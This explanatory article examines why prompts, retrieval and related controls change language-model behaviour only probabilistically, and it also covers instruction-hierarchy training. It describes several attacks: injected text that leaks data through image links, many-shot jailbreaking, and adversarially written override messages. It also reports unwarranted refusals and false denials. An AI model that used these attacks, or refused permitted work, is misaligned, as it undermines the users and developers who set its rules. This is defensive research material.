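# Why prompts and retrieval-augmented generation are probabilistic controls, and when they fail to change model behaviour reliably

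## What it means for a control on a language model to be probabilistic

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains it on a very large body of writing, trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and then lets other developers build products on it, such as a customer-service assistant, a legal search tool, or a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Those developers often can't retrain the model or don't want to pay to do so. Instead, they usually constrain it by writing instructions or adding documents to its input, and sometimes by changing its computation while it generates text.

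Most of these measures are probabilistic controls, which make an output more or less likely without making it certain or impossible. Program code that compares each refund with $100 blocks every larger one, whereas the instruction "never issue a refund above $100" only changes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. The size of that change depends on the rest of the input and on what the model learned in training.

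### How a model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens. The network processes all of them and produces, at the last position, a list of numbers *h* that carries information from the whole text so far. It compares *h* with a learned vector *w*ᵢ for each token in the vocabulary and adds a learned constant *b*ᵢ, which gives one raw score per token, the logit *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

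$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. *T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. A decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The computation then repeats for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a support agent with four possible next moves, each treated as a single token for simplicity. An agent here is a model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions.

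| Next move | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The logits depend on the model's weights and the context. The weights are numbers set during training, including every *w*ᵢ, and they stay the same for every user and request. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, and it changes *h*. So the same token can score high after one text and low after another, even though the weights haven't changed.

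The controls act at different points in this process. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Its tokens become part of the context and change *h* and every logit that follows. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. These passages affect the logits in the same way as a system prompt, but they supply evidence rather than instructions. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the network's internal numbers partway through the computation, without changing the text or the weights. This changes the logits by changing the input to later layers. Constrained decoding takes the logits as the network computed them and sets the probability of every token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a data format, to zero, so the decoder chooses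 only among the remaining tokens.

Lowering a token's logit by any finite amount makes the token less likely but doesn't remove it, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. In the toy case, suppose an instruction lowers the score for "deny the request" by 5, from −1 to −6. At *T* = 1, its probability falls from 1.9% to about 0.013%, or one in 7,600. This is a strong effect, and a developer who tried the prompt fifty times would probably call the problem solved, but the model could still deny the request.

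### Probabilistic and enforced controls

Security engineers already distinguish probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model misbehaves. Microsoft (2025) uses this distinction to describe how it protects its products against instructions that attackers hide in web pages and emails. It classes system prompts as probabilistic and access permissions as deterministic. It also classes as deterministic its fix for a leak reported by an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger. He found that injected text could make a model output an image link with the user's private data in the address, and the user's browser would then send out that data when it loaded the image. Microsoft blocked that route in software, so the link can't leak data this way even if the model produces it.

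An enforced control blocks an action whatever the model outputs. Anthropic also distinguishes such controls from instructions in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers can write "Never push directly to main" in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session, but Anthropic calls such files "context, not enforced configuration". To enforce the rule, developers can write a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it.

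Enforcement covers only what the code checks. Anthropic's *hooks guide* also describes hooks that ask a Claude model when a rule needs judgement. Such a hook always runs, but its verdict comes from another next-token distribution. Constrained decoding has a similar limit, because it checks only the form of the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a grammar as "a contract to ensure the model emits only valid strings", but a valid string can still contain the wrong customer's order number.

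A new release can also change whether a behaviour is guaranteed or only probable. On Claude Opus 5, a developer could force the model to call a tool through a setting in the request. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the same setting now returns an error, and developers who want a tool call should say in the prompt when the tool applies. Developers can still enforce the format of the call, but whether the model makes one is again a matter of probability.

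### The same input twice, and a different input once

Randomness in the system is too narrow an explanation for the weakness of probabilistic defences. Microsoft offers that explanation and gives the decoding step as its example. But it also counts Prompt Shields, its trained classifier for spotting injected instructions, as probabilistic, and a classifier need not draw random numbers.

The word "probabilistic" covers two kinds of unreliability. A model can give different outputs for the same input because the decoder samples at random. It can also follow a rule on every input the developer tested and break it on an untested one, even without randomness, because the network computes different logits for different text.

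Setting the temperature to zero deals with most of the first problem. The formula would then divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. This does nothing for the second problem and can make it worse. Suppose the company in the toy case has a rule that refund disputes go to a human. At *T* = 1, the agent breaks that rule on this input about 80% of the time. At temperature zero, it looks up the order every time, and so always breaks the rule. The reverse case is more deceptive, because if the right action scores only slightly higher than a wrong one, the agent passes the test on every run and the tester sees no sign that a slightly reworded request would make it fail.

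Fixing the random seed has the same limitation. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with matched seeds, inputs and hardware conditions draw identical "random" tokens. This makes a run repeatable but does not prevent a breach.

Even the first problem partly remains on hosted models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

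The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which depend on how busy the server is. A common account instead blames the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores finish, but He points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives results identical to the last bit. When the lab replaced the batch-sensitive routines with ones whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate benchmark of 1,000 requests, even after some optimisation.

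*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the output, as batching can. It finds the effect especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long chain of thought. How often outputs differ depends on the model and the service. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated identical requests at temperature zero gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and under a tenth of the time for the small open model llama3.1-8b.

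This matters less for a developer's rule than those figures suggest. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the flips occur where the top two scores nearly tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that numerical noise barely moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding will therefore rarely change whether a model follows a rule if the tokens that comply with it lead by a wide margin at every step. It can decide the outcome when the rule and some other tendency are close to balanced, but developers would want to know about those cases even if rounding had no effect.

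Some models no longer let developers change the temperature. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores.

### Is a tiny failure probability as good as a guarantee?

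A probabilistic control can be good enough if its chance of failure is small enough. A thief has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key on the first try, and people treat that as zero. If a prompt made a forbidden output equally unlikely, it would not matter in practice that softmax never reaches zero.

The objection is right that a token's probability can be exactly zero. A common setting called top-*k* keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and sets the rest to zero. A similar setting, top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Either setting could make the one-in-7,600 denial from the toy case impossible, but only in that context. The cut-off removes tokens that rank low at that moment, and the same token may rank first after a different text. A forbidden behaviour also usually isn't a single token, since a model can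 deny a refund in thousands of wordings.

A prompt lacks the calculable bound on failure that encryption has. A cryptographer knows how the key was drawn and can calculate the odds for any attacker who can do no better than guess. Someone with access to a language model's logits can calculate the probability of a given output after a given context, but can infer very little from it about the next context. There are too many contexts to check them all. Hydari and Iqbal put the number of possible 20-token texts at about 9.5 × 10⁹³ for a vocabulary of 50,000, and real contexts run to thousands of tokens. No known method proves a ceiling on a large model's failure rate across all of them. Tests can estimate the rate for a stated population of inputs, which is useful as long as the deployed system receives inputs from that population. Attackers deliberately use inputs from outside it. In one public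 contest that Microsoft ran, more than 800 people produced over 370,000 prompts to try to get past its defences. Such a search looks for the rare failing input, so the average failure rate over ordinary inputs is irrelevant to it.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

The problem is worse for agents because they act many times. If a model follows a rule in 99% of actions (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and failures are independent, its chance of completing *n* actions without a breach is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 actions that is 36.6%, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one breach. At 99.9% per action, the chance of a run without a breach rises to 90.5%. For 99% of 100-action runs to be free of breaches, the model can break the rule only about once in 10,000 actions.

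Real failures are not independent, for at least two reasons. First, several failures can share a cause. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists long sessions, ambiguous situations, pressure, and injected text in a file as conditions under which Claude may fail to follow a written rule, and any of these can last for many actions in a row. Second, each output becomes part of the context for the next, so once an agent has taken a forbidden shortcut, the model reads the record of it from then on.

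When failures cluster in certain sessions, more sessions can finish without a failure than independence would imply. In an invented case with the same 1% average, nine sessions in ten are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1% per action, and one in ten is hard, with a rate of 9.1%. About 81% of 100-action sessions then finish without a failure, compared with 36.6% under independence. The improvement is all in the easy sessions, 90% of which finish without a failure, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of the hard ones. A developer who tests only on short, easy tasks will measure a rate close to 0.1% and won't see the 9.1% rate. Asking the model to try again or check its own work also helps less than independence would imply, because the second attempt usually starts from the same misleading file or overlong conversation.

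## How a prompt competes with what the model learned in training

A system prompt can change one behaviour almost completely and barely affect another, even when both instructions are equally clear. Much of the difference comes from the prior, which is the tendency towards an output or behaviour that the model learned in training and has before it reads the current context. Nearly every commercial model is trained to be polite, so an instruction to answer politely needs to change little. An instruction to end a famous proverb with the wrong word has to overcome a strong prior, because the training data contains many copies of the right ending.

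Researchers often describe this competition with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds of some behaviour are 1 to 400 before the prompt, and the prompt is 100 times as likely to appear in text that shows the behaviour as in text that doesn't. The new odds are 100 to 400, so the model still does something else four times in five, even though the prompt was strong evidence.

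### Learning from context as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) applies this reasoning to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. In one example, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although OpenAI never trained it specifically to learn from such lists.

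Their explanation starts from ordinary documents. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a recipe moves from ingredients to steps. A model that predicts the next word well has to work out which kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

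$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as the list of names does, but the words within each line follow the biography pattern, so each line adds evidence for it. Xie and colleagues prove that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero, relative to the right one, as examples accumulate. This requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the awkward joins between examples remove. Longer examples help because more of the prompt resembles ordinary text.

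The proof has two conditions that matter for controlling a model. It describes the limit of infinitely many examples, so at any real prompt length the wrong concepts can keep some weight. The right concept also has to be among those the model learned in training. The group tested this second condition by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. Five concepts generated the text, each a simple random process for producing symbols. When the prompt came from one of the five, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When it came from a new concept, the networks failed to learn the pattern from examples. In Bayesian terms, the new concept had a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, no number of examples could raise its probability above zero.

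Commercial models learn from far more varied text, so few instructions will be completely unfamiliar to them. But many instructions ask for something rare, and the theory predicts that the model will need more evidence for those. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and lists later versions that relax their assumptions.

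### An equation for the switch

Xie and colleagues did not predict how many examples a given commercial or open model would need. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an equation that does. It uses log odds. A behaviour with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking the logarithm turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

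$$\text{log odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log odds}}}$$

Here *b* is the prior, the log odds of the behaviour with no examples and no steering. *N* is the number of examples in the context, and *γ* sets how much they count. The exponent contains a discount *α*, which makes each further example add less than the one before. The term *a·m* covers activation steering: *m* is the strength of the added vector, which the researchers compute by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of text, and *a* is the effect per unit of strength. (One line of their derivation has a minus sign in front of the log odds, which would make examples reduce the probability. The version here follows their definition of log odds and matches their results.)

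A model computes its next-token distribution from logits, which are directly related to log odds. At a temperature of 1, lowering one token's logit by 5 lowers that token's log odds by exactly 5, however likely the token was at the start. The same change in log odds can have very different effects on probability. A drop of 5 reduces the probability of a behaviour from 50% to 0.7%, but from 99.99% only to about 98.5%.

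The invented values *b* = −6, *γ* = 1.5 and *α* = 0.5 illustrate how examples work against a prior. Because *α* = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The last column adds steering worth +3.

| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
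| 16 | 0 | 50% | 95.3% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 98.9% |
| 36 | 3 | 95.3% | 99.75% |
| 64 | 6 | 99.75% | 99.99% |

After four examples the probability is still under 5%, and a developer might conclude that examples don't work for this behaviour. The probability then rises from 18% at 9 examples to 82% at 25. Each example adds slightly less evidence than the previous one, but the switch looks sudden because a given change in log odds moves the probability a lot near even odds and very little near 0% or 100%.

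The odds are even when the examples exactly cancel the combined effect of the prior and the steering. Bigelow and colleagues give the number of examples required as *N*\* = [−(*a·m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)). Without steering, the illustrative case requires (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. Steering worth +3 halves the amount the examples must offset, from 6 to 3, and reduces the number required to (3/1.5)² = 4. Steering worth −3 raises it to 36. A modest change in one control can therefore change behaviour greatly if the other has already brought the model close to even odds.

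After the switch, the model still fails about once in 400 attempts with 64 examples, which is too often for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Reducing this to one failure in 10,000 would take about 103 examples, and one in a million about 175.

The equation also describes how an attacker can overcome training. Suppose *b* is low because the company trained the model not to behave in a certain way. A user can fill the context with examples of the model behaving that way. These examples are evidence against what the model learned in training, and enough of them make the forbidden behaviour more likely than not. Security researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking, and Bigelow and colleagues took three of their datasets from earlier work on it. A safety test with only a handful of examples could measure a failure rate near zero even when a few dozen more would make the model switch to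 the forbidden behaviour.

*N* counts worked examples, whereas most system prompts consist mainly of instructions. In the Bayesian account, an instruction is also evidence and should shift the log odds, but Bigelow and colleagues did not measure by how much. Developers therefore can't use the equation to calculate how many examples have the same effect as one sentence of instructions.

### How well the equation fits

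In one test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, sentences about finance and asked it to label each one positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the context reassigned the labels so that each stood for a different sentiment from usual. The model's training favoured the ordinary meanings, while the examples were evidence for the new ones. As the number of examples grew, the model switched to the new meanings, and a steering vector computed from the difference between the two labellings shifted the point at which it switched. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the measured probabilities.

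The main tests used five sets of 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set matches a persona that ordinary training makes unlikely, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The contexts held between 0 and 128 examples of answers in character. For each number of examples and each steering strength, the researchers averaged the model's probability of an in-character answer over 100 randomly chosen sequences. They then fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* on most of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the rest. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size. For the predicted switching points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the three models.

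These are strong results for an equation with four constants, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The held-out data were new steering strengths for the same persona and model. For a new behaviour, a developer would have to take new measurements and fit the constants again. Apart from the scrambled labels, every task was a choice between "yes" and "no", whereas a real agent chooses among thousands of possible continuations. Almost all the models were small. The researchers repeated the test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 and again found a correlation of 0.98, with the switch coming after only a few examples, but they leave larger and more capable models to future work.

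The equation also describes averages. A predicted probability of 95% over 100 random sequences doesn't reveal which sequences fail, and failures could cluster on particular examples or questions. A correlation of 0.98 is also weak evidence about rare failures. The measured probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, so a formula that captures this large swing will correlate well with them even if it predicts a 0.1% failure rate after the switch when the true rate is 1%. That tenfold error matters more for reliability than the overall correlation does.

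The correlation fell to 0.87 for personas that training already makes likely, such as an interest in science. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, whatever the examples showed. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model.

### Is the model really Bayesian?

A good fit to a Bayesian equation doesn't prove that a model carries out Bayesian inference. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes competing explanations of how in-context learning works, and some of the evidence fits the Bayesian one poorly.

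The discount *α* corrects for a way that language models depart from Bayesian reasoning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who treats the examples as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first, which corresponds to *α* = 0. Earlier studies had found that the effect of context on language models grows more slowly than this, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues added the discount.

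Another difficulty is that the order of the examples affects accuracy, which it wouldn't for a reasoner who treated them as independent. When Xie and colleagues gave one of their small networks the same four examples in all 24 orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40%, much as other researchers had found with GPT-3. In some settings, a few examples also gave worse results than none. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unusual layout of a prompt with examples lowers accuracy at first, and that more examples then make up the loss. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues can't reproduce this dip, because in it examples of a behaviour can only raise that behaviour's probability.

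Raventós, Paul, Chen and Ganguli, whom Bigelow and colleagues cite, challenge the Bayesian account more directly in a paper on "non-Bayesian in-context learning". They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on regression problems. With enough variety in training, the networks solved new problems better than a Bayesian estimator whose prior covered only the training problems. A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the networks behaved like a Bayesian estimator with a broader prior, but a suitable choice of prior can make a great many behaviours look Bayesian after the fact.

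These objections don't affect the narrower part of the account that is useful for controlling a model. Context and prior both shift the log odds, so the same context can have a large or negligible effect depending on where the model starts. A developer can rely on this without knowing what the network computes internally, but needs to measure the individual weights for each model and task.

### When the likely answer beats the right one

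The prior a model learned in training can affect its accuracy even on a task with only one correct answer. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the reader moves each one back. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task and ten others, with the temperature at zero so that random sampling could not explain the errors. With the common 13-place shift, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

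To make the improbable answers, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, had another model replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled most of the words. The cipher and the instructions stayed the same, so the drop in accuracy came from the change in the answers. The errors also tend towards plausible text. Given a message with a 12-place shift that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The reply is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the message.

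Bayes' rule suggests why this happens. The best output maximises the probability of the input given the output, multiplied by the probability of the output on its own. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. A model that decodes imperfectly leaves several candidates open, and the second factor then gives the more ordinary sentence an advantage. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem that training poses, and so to predict which tasks will be hard. They state that they are not claiming models compute these two factors.

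GPT-4's accuracy depended on how common the task was, as well as how common the answer was. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is equally difficult but has no such use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 also handled a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places much better than ciphers with rarer shifts. The 13-place shift appears on the internet over 100 times as often as the 12-place shift because people use it to hide spoilers.

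These failures partly reflect a lack of skill rather than an overruled instruction, because the models attempted the right task but did it badly. The memo trap, a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, avoids this problem. The prize was a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One memo trap item asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model only has to copy a word from the instruction, but the memorised ending is "fonder", and larger models gave the memorised ending more often. This may be because larger models learn the proverb more firmly, so that the prior grew faster than the instruction's influence.

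These results show that what a model learned in training can override a clear instruction, but they come from older models and don't measure how often this happens in current ones. The same group repeated part of its work on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reported large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time when asked to form an acronym from the second letters of a list of words, compared with 100% for the usual version, which uses the first letters.

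Some of the gap remained on the cipher, where o1-preview's accuracy ran from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The researchers suspected that some tasks were too easy to reveal an effect, since a model that scores 100% on two versions of a task shows no difference between them. They made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with the letter *i*. The model then sorted words into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order, although its accuracy on the two had been similar with the easier lists. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, and did so on some rare tasks even though its accuracy was nearly perfect. Working through a problem step by step appears to strengthen the evidence, but it takes more tokens when the prior favours a wrong answer.

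Later work on the cipher supports the same conclusion. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decode the familiar shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well and others less accurately. Its own method has a model write detailed instructions for a task. The resulting prompts helped most on the rare shifts, perhaps because they spelled out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. On a shift of 10, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved and GPT-4o got worse. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers to look for the prior itself. Nothing in its messages favours one shift over another, so any shift the model prefers reflects its own tendency.

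These tests don't cover the leading models of 2026, which may well decode every shift correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that involve no probabilistic judgement, such as a module that runs Python code. This remedy doesn't depend on better models, because a ten-line program decodes a 12-place shift as reliably as a 13-place one. The model still has to call the program and pass it the right message.

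### Habits from later training

The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also creates priors. Companies train the model on collections of example conversations, with each collection meant to teach something specific, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) shows that models also learn accidental features of these collections. If most of the formally worded requests in the data ask for code, the model can learn to treat formal wording as a cue to write code.

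In their simplest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 is asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. The researchers tried many rewordings of a similar sum, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is this true: 2+5=7?" every time, but never rejected "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". When "Answer only yes or no" was added to the question, Haiku still failed 95% of the time. No clear pattern in the wording separated the versions that worked from those that failed. A developer who tested only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would not have found the error.

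Anthropic's training data are private, so the researchers traced causes in Tülu 3, a model for which Ai2 has published all the training examples. One collection of about 11,000 prompts trains the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model learned to deny them. It also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked in the same form. To check this explanation, the researchers trained new versions of the model. Removing the questions about false inventions reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions of the same form about real inventions.

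In the Bayesian account, the phrasing "When did X invent Y?" had become strong evidence that a denial should follow. The developer chooses the context, but training determines how much each part of it counts, so a feature the developer would never notice can outweigh an explicit instruction. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort in ten words or fewer and with no code, but the model answers at length and includes code.

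Models from several companies showed these failures. Murray and colleagues built an automated search that composes prompts, has another model score the answers, and concentrates on the features that produced the worst ones. They examined 75 prompts from this search for each model and each type of failure. In the search for unwarranted refusals, every prompt drew one from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% of prompts for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a targeted search finds failures, and everyday users would meet them far less often. But when the researchers reworded the most successful prompts 20 times and sampled each version 100 times, the models generally still failed in tens of per cent of cases. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also kept the habits, and reinforcement learning after training on the example conversations strengthened some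 and weakened others without removing them.

Context weakened these habits, but not simply by supplying evidence against them. The researchers put sample exchanges before Tülu 3's invention questions. Exchanges in which the assistant correctly accepted a true fact reduced the wrongful denials. Unrelated exchanges also reduced them, as did exchanges in which the assistant issued denials, even though those are evidence for the unwanted behaviour. With ten sample denials, the model was less prone to deny true facts than with no context. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 had learned the habit for short, standalone questions, and that any preceding text made the input look less like the training examples.

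They also repeated their search on Claude models with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, and those that remained were harder to reproduce. The researchers see two possible reasons for the improvement. The prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, which may help the model choose correctly, and they also add a great deal of text, which weakened the habit in Tülu 3 regardless of its content. If length caused much of the improvement, a developer who shortens a system prompt to save money could bring the old failures back, even by cutting only sentences that seem irrelevant to the behaviour.

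## System prompts: how they get their authority and how often they are obeyed

Companies give system prompts authority by training models to put more weight on text that carries a certain label. This produces a learned tendency whose strength depends on the model, the rule, and the text that contradicts the rule. Training can also make a model respond to features of its input that nobody intended. Tülu 3, for example, learned to deny true facts about inventions because of how users phrased the question.

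### A label in a shared stream of text

A chat application combines text from several sources: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the output of tools, such as search results or files. The provider's software joins all of this into one sequence of ordinary text and labels each message with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for that purpose. One token might mark the start of the system prompt and another the start of the user's turn.

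In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI explain that only the application developer can supply a system message. The software enforces this, so a user can't edit or delete the message. But a user can write a message that contradicts it, and a web page can contain text that contradicts both. When the paper was written, models often gave such text the same priority as the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues compare this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine.

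Operating systems solved that problem with privilege levels, and databases solved a similar one by keeping commands separate from the data users enter. In both cases, code enforces the separation. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing an order of priority.

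A clean separation between instructions and content would also be hard to define. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only content to report. If the user wants the assistant to reply to them, the same question becomes a request to act on, and it may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details. Software that removed every request from incoming email would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to legitimate requests.

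### How training creates the priority

Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If it isn't, the model should ignore the lower-ranking instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed without it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this with two kinds of examples.

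For compatible instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, places them at different levels of the hierarchy, and trains the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For example, if the system message asks for a translation and the text to translate contains a command, the model should translate the command.

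Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. They also tried describing the hierarchy in the system prompt without any training, which worked far less well. This makes sense, because an instruction to put the system prompt first has only as much influence as the system prompt already has. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and they thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

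OpenAI later added a level. The system message now holds the provider's own rules, and the application developer writes a separate developer message that ranks between it and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training set that OpenAI released in March, define the intended behaviour for these four levels with sets of responses. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then

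$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the developer wants answers in French. After two steps, the set contains only French responses without the PIN. If a user then asks for the PIN, the set stays the same because no response in it reveals the PIN. The formula describes what the trainers reward, but the network doesn't compute these sets and can output a response outside all of them.

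The training uses reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. The instructions are easy to follow on their own, such as including a certain word or keeping a password secret, so a failure suggests that the conflicting message caused it rather than the difficulty of the task. A second model, with its safety training removed, writes a message for the slot, tests it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and the update makes answers that pass the check more likely. As the model in training improves, the second model has to write messages that are harder to resist.

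This raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains depended on which roles were in conflict. On one set of human-written conversations, the share of correct responses rose from 84% to 95% when users contradicted the system message, and from 83% to 95% when they contradicted the developer. The share stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message.

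After the training, GPT-5-Mini did worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users like its style fell from 46% to 40%. A model can also score high on obedience by refusing too much. To discourage this, the training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Training without these requests gave slightly higher average robustness, at 95.7%, but helpfulness on a separate safety test was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% for the full training set.

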